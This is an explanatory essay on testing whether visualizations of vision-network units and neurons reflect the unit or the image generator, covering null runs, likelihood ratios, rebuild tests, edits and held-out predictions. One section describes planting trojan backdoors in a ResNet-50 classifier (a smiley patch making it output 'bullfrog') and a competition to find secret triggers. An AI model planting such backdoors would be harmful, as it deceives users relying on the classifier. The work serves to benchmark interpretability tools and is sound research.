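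Replacing "face" with "eye-like spots" wouldn't solve the problem. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped parts between images and found that a single facial feature accounted for most of the response in most neurons, while combinations of parts added very little. At some recording sites that feature was the eyes or the mouth, but at others the outer face and body contributed more. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells also respond to parts of an image where the surroundings, such as a body, imply a face. Those responses must depend on more than the local shape of an eye.

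### When nobody can find a name

A missing name is weaker evidence against a single feature when people often fail to name single features. Suppose half the units in a layer respond to one feature and half to several, and people come up with a name, usually a spurious one, for 30% of the mixed units. If they can name 90% of the single features, 12.5% of the unnamed units have a single feature. If they can name only 40%, because the layer is full of textures and curves that have no word, the proportion is 46%, close to the 50% among all units.

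A classifier's output units are probably close to the first case because their classes already have names, while units in early and middle layers are probably closer to the second.

Prediction can show whether people who can't name a theme only lack the words for it. If they still pick the more activating photograph, they have noticed something in the images that affects the unit's activation. But this doesn't show that they noticed only one thing. A person who has seen both animal faces and car bodies among a unit's reference images will correctly choose a new face and a new car, even if the unit responds to faces and cars for unrelated reasons.

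A better test shows participants reference images of one kind and asks them about images of another. For the unit that responds to the centipede, the truck and the bridge, the references would all be centipedes, and participants would choose between a truck that activates the unit and one that doesn't. If they do better than chance, the centipedes and trucks share a feature that the unit responds to, even if nobody can describe it. If they don't, the unit may respond to separate features, or to a shared one that people can't see.

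Researchers can also run such a test with a statistical model, without having to name the shared features. For each site, Sharma and colleagues fitted a model that predicted responses to ordinary objects from features computed by an image classifier, leaving out all real and illusory faces. They then used the model to predict the site's preference for illusory faces over matched objects. Across sites, the correlation between predicted and observed preferences was 0.71 in the central part and 0.76 in the anterior part. The responses to illusory faces therefore depend largely on features that also affect the responses to ordinary objects, although no everyday word covers these features and each site may have several. A failed prediction would have been harder to interpret, because the classifier might lack a feature that the neurons use.

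## Tests that separate the unit's contribution from the generator's

To find out whether a theme that judges agree on comes from the unit, researchers have to change the unit, the generator or the picture and check whether the theme remains.

### The same procedure without the unit

In a null run, the researcher replaces only the unit and keeps the same generator, search length, judges, and rule for choosing which images to display. If the theme still appears about as often, the original images give no reason to attribute it to the unit.

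Research on reconstructing pictures from brain scans provides an example of what happens without this check. In these systems, a translator, often a linear regression, usually turns brain activity into image features, and a generator turns those features into a picture. One published method made five pictures for each image that a person had viewed and displayed the one that most resembled that image. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested this method after shuffling the values of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, across the test images, so the data no longer showed which image the person had seen. Picking the best of five pictures still produced convincing matches.

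The original scans may well have contained useful information, but the displayed pictures were poor evidence of it because the method could produce similar pictures from scrambled data.

Shirakawa and colleagues think the cause is *output dimension collapse*. With ridge regression, a common kind of linear regression, the predicted features for a new scan are

$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,y_i$$

where yᵢ is the list of features of the i-th training image. Brain activity affects only the weights mᵢ, so every prediction is a mixture of the training images' features, even if the input is random. In the dataset that the method used, the features that came from image captions formed only about 40 clusters, each of which a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe. The test images belonged to the same clusters. A random scan therefore tends to give a prediction near some familiar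 subject, and the diffusion model adds the photographic detail. When the researchers left a whole cluster out of the training data, the translator often failed to assign even one of its images to the right cluster.

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) shows that the collapse doesn't require clusters. If each image has 10,000 features and the translator learned from 1,200 images, its predictions can cover at most 1,200 of the 10,000 dimensions.

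Activation maximization shares some of brain decoding's weaknesses. Its generator makes almost anything look plausible, and a researcher may run several searches and publish the clearest result. But it has no translator, and it measures the unit's activation for each image it makes, whereas brain decoding does not measure how the person's brain would respond to the reconstruction. If an image gives an artificial unit an activation of 16, the unit does respond that strongly to it, however odd the image looks, though the theme that people see in the image can still be spurious. For a noisy neuron, the experimenter should show the final images again, because the highest of many measurements is partly luck.

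Nothing restricts a search through a generator's codes to mixtures of training codes. But a similar restriction applies if researchers fit a linear model to a neuron's recorded responses and optimize images for the model. With ridge regression, the model's weights are a mixture of the features of the images shown to the neuron, so the model can't respond to features outside that mixture, even if the neuron does.

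One null is to shuffle the activations among the images in each round. This leaves an evolutionary search without a direction, so the result shows what the generator and the search produce by themselves. But these images never reach extreme activations, and may look tamer than real preferred images for that reason alone. Another null is to maximize a random mixture of a layer's units, similar to the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tried in BERT. This gives the search a direction, but the images may partly reflect meaningful units in the mixture, in which case some of their themes won't come from the generator.

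Another test substitutes a different real unit. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a similar comparison for brain decoding. They replace a scan with one from another picture and measure how much the score drops. They call this drop neural dependence and say that nobody has yet validated it on independent data. Suppose a method identifies the right picture 80% of the time when guessing would give 50%. With a scan from a different category it scores 50%, but with a scan from another picture in the same category it still scores 70%. Then 20 of the 30 points above chance came from the category and only 10 from the particular picture. Likewise, to find out whether a bird unit responds to a particular kind of beak, the useful comparison is with other bird units, since a truck unit would differ in almost every way.

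*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares 100 neurons that have a counterpart in a second model with 100 randomly chosen neurons, using the same image collection and judging for both groups. This can show whether the matched neurons are unusually selective, but not how often the judge would find a single theme with no unit involved, because every neuron in the comparison is real.

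If a theme rarely appears in null runs, the procedure isn't adding it to every image. The theme may still not be what the unit responds to, because it may only appear alongside the real cue. For example, feathers may appear in the images because the unit responds to beaks.

### What a shared theme is worth

With a null rate in hand, a researcher can calculate how much a theme should count. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, do this with the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a convincing result appears when a claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false:

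$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{theme}\mid\text{unit responds to it})}{P(\text{theme}\mid\text{unit does not})}$$

They argue that the denominator, how often spurious effects look convincing, usually matters more than the numerator. Most genuine effects look convincing, so the strength of the evidence depends on that rate.

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a unit responds to curved edges. Judges report curved edges in 90% of runs with real units that respond to them and in 60% of null runs. The ratio is 1.5, so a report of curved edges raises the probability to only 60%. Now suppose the theme persists after a change of generator in 70% of cases where the unit responds to it and in 5% of null cases. The ratio is 14, so a theme that persists raises the probability from 50% to 93%. Changing the generator misses more genuine themes than the original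 display, but it provides much better evidence because spurious themes rarely pass.

These invented rates are exact, but real rates have to be estimated from a limited number of runs. If one null run in 20 passes, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. At 25%, the ratio would be 2.8 and the probability 74%. The two ratios can be multiplied to get 21 only if the tests are independent, and they aren't if the same judge picked the theme from the same first display.

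Choosing the best result afterwards raises the null rate quickly. If a theme appears in a fraction γ of single null runs, it appears in at least one of m independent runs with probability

$$1-(1-\gamma)^m$$

If a theme has a γ = 10% chance of appearing in a null run, it has a 41% chance of appearing in at least one of five independent null runs. If the theme appears in 90% of real runs, it is 9 times as likely in a single real run as in a single null run, but only about 2.4 times as likely when each side has five runs to choose from. The null display must therefore be selected in the same way as the real one, because comparing the best of five real displays with a single null display overstates the evidence for the theme.

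For illustration, Kamitani and Shirakawa assume that 95% of genuine brain-to-image reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so realism has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. They also assume that 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones correctly identify the viewed picture among 100, which gives a ratio of 90. Making a unit's images look better therefore needn't add any evidence about the unit.

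### Rebuilding known images

If a unit's preferred images never show bars on plain grey, either the unit doesn't prefer them or the generator can't make them. To check the generator, the researcher takes an image of bars on grey and adjusts the generator's input code until the output matches that image as closely as possible. The researcher then compares the two images and measures the unit's activation for each.

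The earlier unit weights three pixels by 1, 1 and 0, and the generator can produce only images of the form (z, z, z). The target image (1, 1, 0) gives an activation of 2. The closest image the generator can produce is (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), which gives an activation of 1.33 and has a bright third pixel where the target has a black one. The generator causes both the lower activation and the bright pixel.

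Shirakawa and colleagues ran a version of this test on image reconstruction. They gave each generator the true features of a known image instead of features predicted from brain scans. The text-to-image methods produced pictures that had similar subjects to the originals but did not look much like them. An older method that adjusts an image to match a classifier's activations came much closer. The text-to-image methods therefore could not have reproduced what a person saw, even with perfect brain decoding.

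They also rebuilt images from different layers of VGG-19, which has 19 layers. Adjusting the pixels directly worked reasonably well up to about layer 11. Adding a weak image prior extended this to layer 13, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to layer 15. The trained generator's advantage probably depends on the target being an ordinary photograph, so scoring well on photographs doesn't guarantee that it can rebuild bars on a grey background. The test set should include the unusual images that would distinguish between the competing explanations.

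When a system has several stages, a test can show which one loses information. Otsuka and colleagues find the mixture of training features closest to the true features, which is the best prediction a linear translator could make. This calculation requires no brain data. As they reduced the training images from 1,200 to 150, the pictures made from these best predictions became noticeably worse. Those made from the true features stayed nearly perfect, so the limit lay in the translator, not the generator.

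If a rebuilt image keeps both the cue and the activation, the generator can produce what the unit responds to. The search may still never find it, which the researcher can check by starting a search from the rebuilt image's code. A poor copy is harder to interpret because the matching process may have missed a better one. If attempts from many starting points all fail, the cue's absence from the unit's preferred images is almost no evidence about the unit. Wang and Ponce ran a test of this kind when they compared how well their two generators copied 101 photographs, but they measured the match in pixels, not in a neuron's response.

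Text-to-image generators have the same limitation. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels for units and an image generator to illustrate those labels, so it can miss a concept that the generator fails to draw. The paper's example is "weighted axis".

### Another generator at the same activation

To see whether a theme depends on the generator, the researcher uses a second generator to find images that activate the same unit, then compares images from the two generators at equal activation. The activations need to match because a unit's images may change with its activation level, as they did for the tennis feature. If one generator's images reach an activation of 20 and the other's only 12, a difference between them may come from the activation level rather than the generators.

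The comparison should also guard against the judge's bias. Someone who has seen only the first generator's images should write down the theme. A second person should then look for that theme in the second generator's images, which are mixed with images for other units, without knowing which unit each image belongs to.

A tempting alternative is to ask people which of two sets from the second generator belongs with a set from the first. This can give impressive scores for crude reasons. Suppose the units fall into k equally common kinds, such as bird units and vehicle units, and judges can recognize the kind but nothing finer. Shirakawa and colleagues derive the expected accuracy for the equivalent task with brain scans:

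$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{0.5}{k}+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

where q is the accuracy when the two choices are of different kinds. If q is 1, judges score 75% with two kinds and 95% with ten, without noticing anything specific to one unit. The wrong choice should therefore come from a unit with similar images.

If the theme appears with both generators, the peculiarities of either one can't explain it by themselves, but biases that both learned from the same photographs still can. Agreement between the generators can also be too weak to be much evidence about any single unit. In the macaque recordings, for example, matched pairs of images were only slightly more alike than unmatched ones.

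If the theme disappears with the second generator, the researcher can use that generator to rebuild the first generator's images and measure the unit's activation again. If the copies keep the activation but lose the theme, the theme isn't needed to activate the unit. If they keep both, the second generator can show the theme, but its search found other images, perhaps of another facet. If they lose both, the second generator may be unable to show the theme, so the theme's disappearance isn't evidence that it came from the first generator.

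### Units with a planted cue

These tests would be easier to trust if researchers already knew what some of the units detect. Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 class-pair test used output units with known labels. Later researchers have planted cues that nobody would guess from the label.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to make 12 strange associations, or trojans. A small smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network label the image "bullfrog". A fork in the scene tended to produce the label "cicada", and a picture of a piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans was labelled "ruler". Each trojan triggered by an emoji-like patch or a style required altering only one training image in 3,000. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

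The "bullfrog" output unit now had at least two facets, frogs and smiley emojis, and the researchers knew about both. They tested seven existing methods for making images and two new ones. Each method produced 100 images for every trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met that method's objective. They then asked 1,000 people to choose the trigger from eight options. For each method, 100 people saw only its images, and another 100 saw images from all nine methods.

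With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If people knew the answer in some cases and guessed in the rest, they knew it in about 42%. No method worked for the style triggers. Combining the images from all nine methods gave the best results overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods with different priors reveal different things, in ways that are hard to predict.

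Images of hidden units were less useful than images of the output unit. The researchers chose the ten hidden units that most increased the altered output, but many of these units' images showed features with little connection to the trigger. The network may recognize a trigger through a pattern of activity in many units, in which case no single unit's images would show it clearly.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the 12 known triggers and describes attempts to find four secret ones: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. Together, the methods in the benchmark and the competition have helped people identify every patch and every natural object, but the styles remain hard to identify.

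Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. One of them made no images and instead looked for words describing concepts that affected only the altered network. This is a sensible control, but a researcher studying an ordinary unit has no copy of the network that lacks only the unknown concept.

In another entry, which used very weak image priors and rewarded variety, the class's natural features tended to obscure the planted ones. The same could easily happen to a rare facet of an ordinary unit.

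Some guesses counted as wrong may have been right about the unit. For the "punching bag" output, whose secret trigger was a potted plant, one entry guessed boxing gloves. A network trained on photographs of punching bags probably associates them with boxing gloves. The experimenters knew only one of the things each altered unit responded to.

The planted associations also varied in strength. Patches produced the intended answer at least 92% of the time, but a fork produced "cicada" only 31% of the time, so a method that failed to show a fork may have missed a fairly weak cue. However, Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which could make the triggers easier to find than real faults.

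Finding planted cues shows that a method can reveal cues of that type in similar units. If the method regularly misses styles, their absence from its images is not evidence that a unit ignores style. Biological neurons have no known labels to compare with, so *Letting the neural code speak* tests its descriptions with new images. It uses a "digital twin", a model that predicts a neuron's responses, to run many tests without further recording, though the tests can be no more reliable than the twin.

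### Whether the network treats the images like photographs

An image can strongly activate a unit through a path in the network that is never active for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues checked for this in the output units of GoogLeNet, using images made with Olah and colleagues' version of activation maximization. At each layer, they compared the activations from a photograph of a class, such as a cat, with those from the image optimized for that class.

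A score of 1 meant that the optimized image resembled photographs of its class as much as those photographs resembled each other, and 0 meant that it resembled them no more than photographs of another class did. The scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So an optimized cat image could strongly activate the cat unit even though its activations in most of the earlier layers were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for a pizza photograph were.

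Early layers respond to simple features such as colour and edges, so some difference there is harmless. But the mismatch extended to layers that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs. They recommend using such visualizations alongside photographs from the dataset, to explore ideas rather than confirm them. The result applies to one method and one network, and a generator that makes natural-looking images might score better. It would still need further tests, because images that the network processes like photographs can include branches and grass that the generator usually adds.

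Somebody with access to a network can make its visualizations unrelated to its ordinary behaviour, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a user could be guaranteed to learn anything from a visualization about a unit's response to a new image. They assume the user has the images that produce the unit's highest and lowest possible activations and knows both values.

Even a linear unit with two pixels is too complicated. Suppose each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, and compare these units:

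$$s_A=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad s_B=0.1x_1+0.9x_2$$

Units A and B both have their lowest activation, 0, when both pixels are black, and their highest, 1, when both are white, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, unit A activates at 0.9 and unit B at 0.1. A user who saw only the extremes could do no better than guess 0.5 for either unit, and couldn't tell whether the activation was closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

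Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for trained neural networks and several simpler families of functions. Accurate prediction is guaranteed only if the function is constant or a straight line with a single input. A user who knows that activation changes very slowly between similar images can at least tell which extreme a new activation is closer to.

These guarantees cover the worst case, so they don't mean that visualizations are useless in practice. In Borowski and colleagues' study, participants who saw optimized images picked the more activating photograph 82% of the time. The proofs also concern only one image at each extreme. Measuring the activation for the image with one white pixel would distinguish unit A from unit B, which is why images at intermediate activation levels and deliberate edits are useful.

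### Adding and removing the cue

An edit can separate a cue from its usual companions. Suppose the images for a unit suggest either trucks or rows of dark bars. The researcher takes a photograph of a truck with a barred grille and makes versions without the bars, without the truck, and without either. The activations might be:

| | With bars | Without bars |
|---|---|---|
| With truck | 12 | 3 |
| Without truck | 11 | 2 |

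In this invented case, the bars add 9 whether or not the truck is there, while the truck adds only 1. If the bars alone had produced an activation of 3 instead of 11, the unit would respond strongly only to the bars and truck together. Removing the bars from the truck would not distinguish these cases on its own, because the activation falls from 12 to 3 in both. The researcher also has to add the bars to a new setting, and should repeat both tests with several photographs.

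*LINE* uses an image-editing model to remove the object named in a unit's label while keeping the rest of the scene, then measures the unit again. The editing model sometimes leaves the object in place or introduces visible flaws, so an unexpected result could come from a bad label or a bad edit.

A control edit helps check whether flaws introduced by the editor affect the activation. If removing a similar-sized patch of sky lowers the activation as much as removing the bars, the unit may be responding to those flaws. The editor's biases can also affect the result, since it may replace a truck with an empty road each time. Cutting and pasting by hand looks cruder, but the researcher knows exactly what changed.

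One of the new methods in the 2023 benchmark makes a synthetic patch that changes the classifier's answer, finds pieces of real photographs that produce similar activations, and pastes them into other photographs to see which have the same effect. Casper and colleagues developed it partly because a synthetic image can look meaningful to people while affecting the network through a hidden pattern. If pasting in a piece of a real fork also changes the answer, the fork is a more believable explanation.

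If adding the cue raises activation in many settings and control edits do not, the unit responds to the cue or to something the edit always adds with it. If adding the cue has no effect, the unit may also need a second cue, or the cue may be in the wrong place or at the wrong size. Such mismatches are common for neurons with small receptive fields, so the experimenter should vary the position before rejecting the cue.

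### Predicting activation for new photographs

A label that describes a unit correctly should predict the unit's activation on photographs that weren't used to choose the label. These photographs don't come from the generator, so a label based on a theme found only in the generator's images will fail this test.

The simplest test is to collect new photographs that fit the label and count how many activate the unit. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example of why such checks are necessary. The most activating images for one ResNet-18 unit suggested both curly, dense hair and small, round whiskers. When they tested each concept separately, the activation rate was 0.98 for the hair and 0.26 for the whiskers. The whiskers probably appeared in the original images because the curly-haired animals also had them.

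A high activation rate isn't enough to establish a unit's concept, because the unit may respond to many other things too. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 units with photographs from Google Images. It counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the matching photographs activated the unit, and 32 units passed. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", was active for 95% of the matching photographs but also for 53% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so activation is only weak evidence that a photograph shows a snowy mountain.

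Another unit, labelled "snow, mountain", was active for 80% of matching photographs and 40% of the others. It barely passed the threshold, but its ratio of 2.0 is slightly better. The study also tested whether activations were significantly higher for matching photographs, and they were for 29 of the 32 units. With enough photographs, though, even a tiny difference is significant. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) therefore also requires a minimum effect size of 0.33 on held-out images. If this is Cliff's delta, the usual measure for such comparisons, and there are no ties, a matching image must have a higher activation than a non-matching one in about two thirds of random pairs.

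Both studies divide photographs into those that fit the label and those that don't. A more demanding test is to predict how strongly the unit will respond. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a model reads a label and predicts activations for image patches on a scale from 0 to 10. For a unit labelled as responding to green vegetation, one patch had a true value of 5 and a prediction of 9, while several patches with true values of 1 or 2 had predictions of 0. The predictions separated strong from weak patches but exaggerated the difference. This might be accurate enough for a researcher who wants to know only what the unit prefers, but the unit may also respond weakly to things other than plants.

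A label can fail to predict a unit's activation because it is wrong or too vague, or because the person or model making the predictions doesn't recognize the cue. Success can be ambiguous too, because "truck" and "rows of dark bars" may predict activation almost equally well unless the researcher includes photographs that fit only one label, such as a picket fence and a truck seen from behind.
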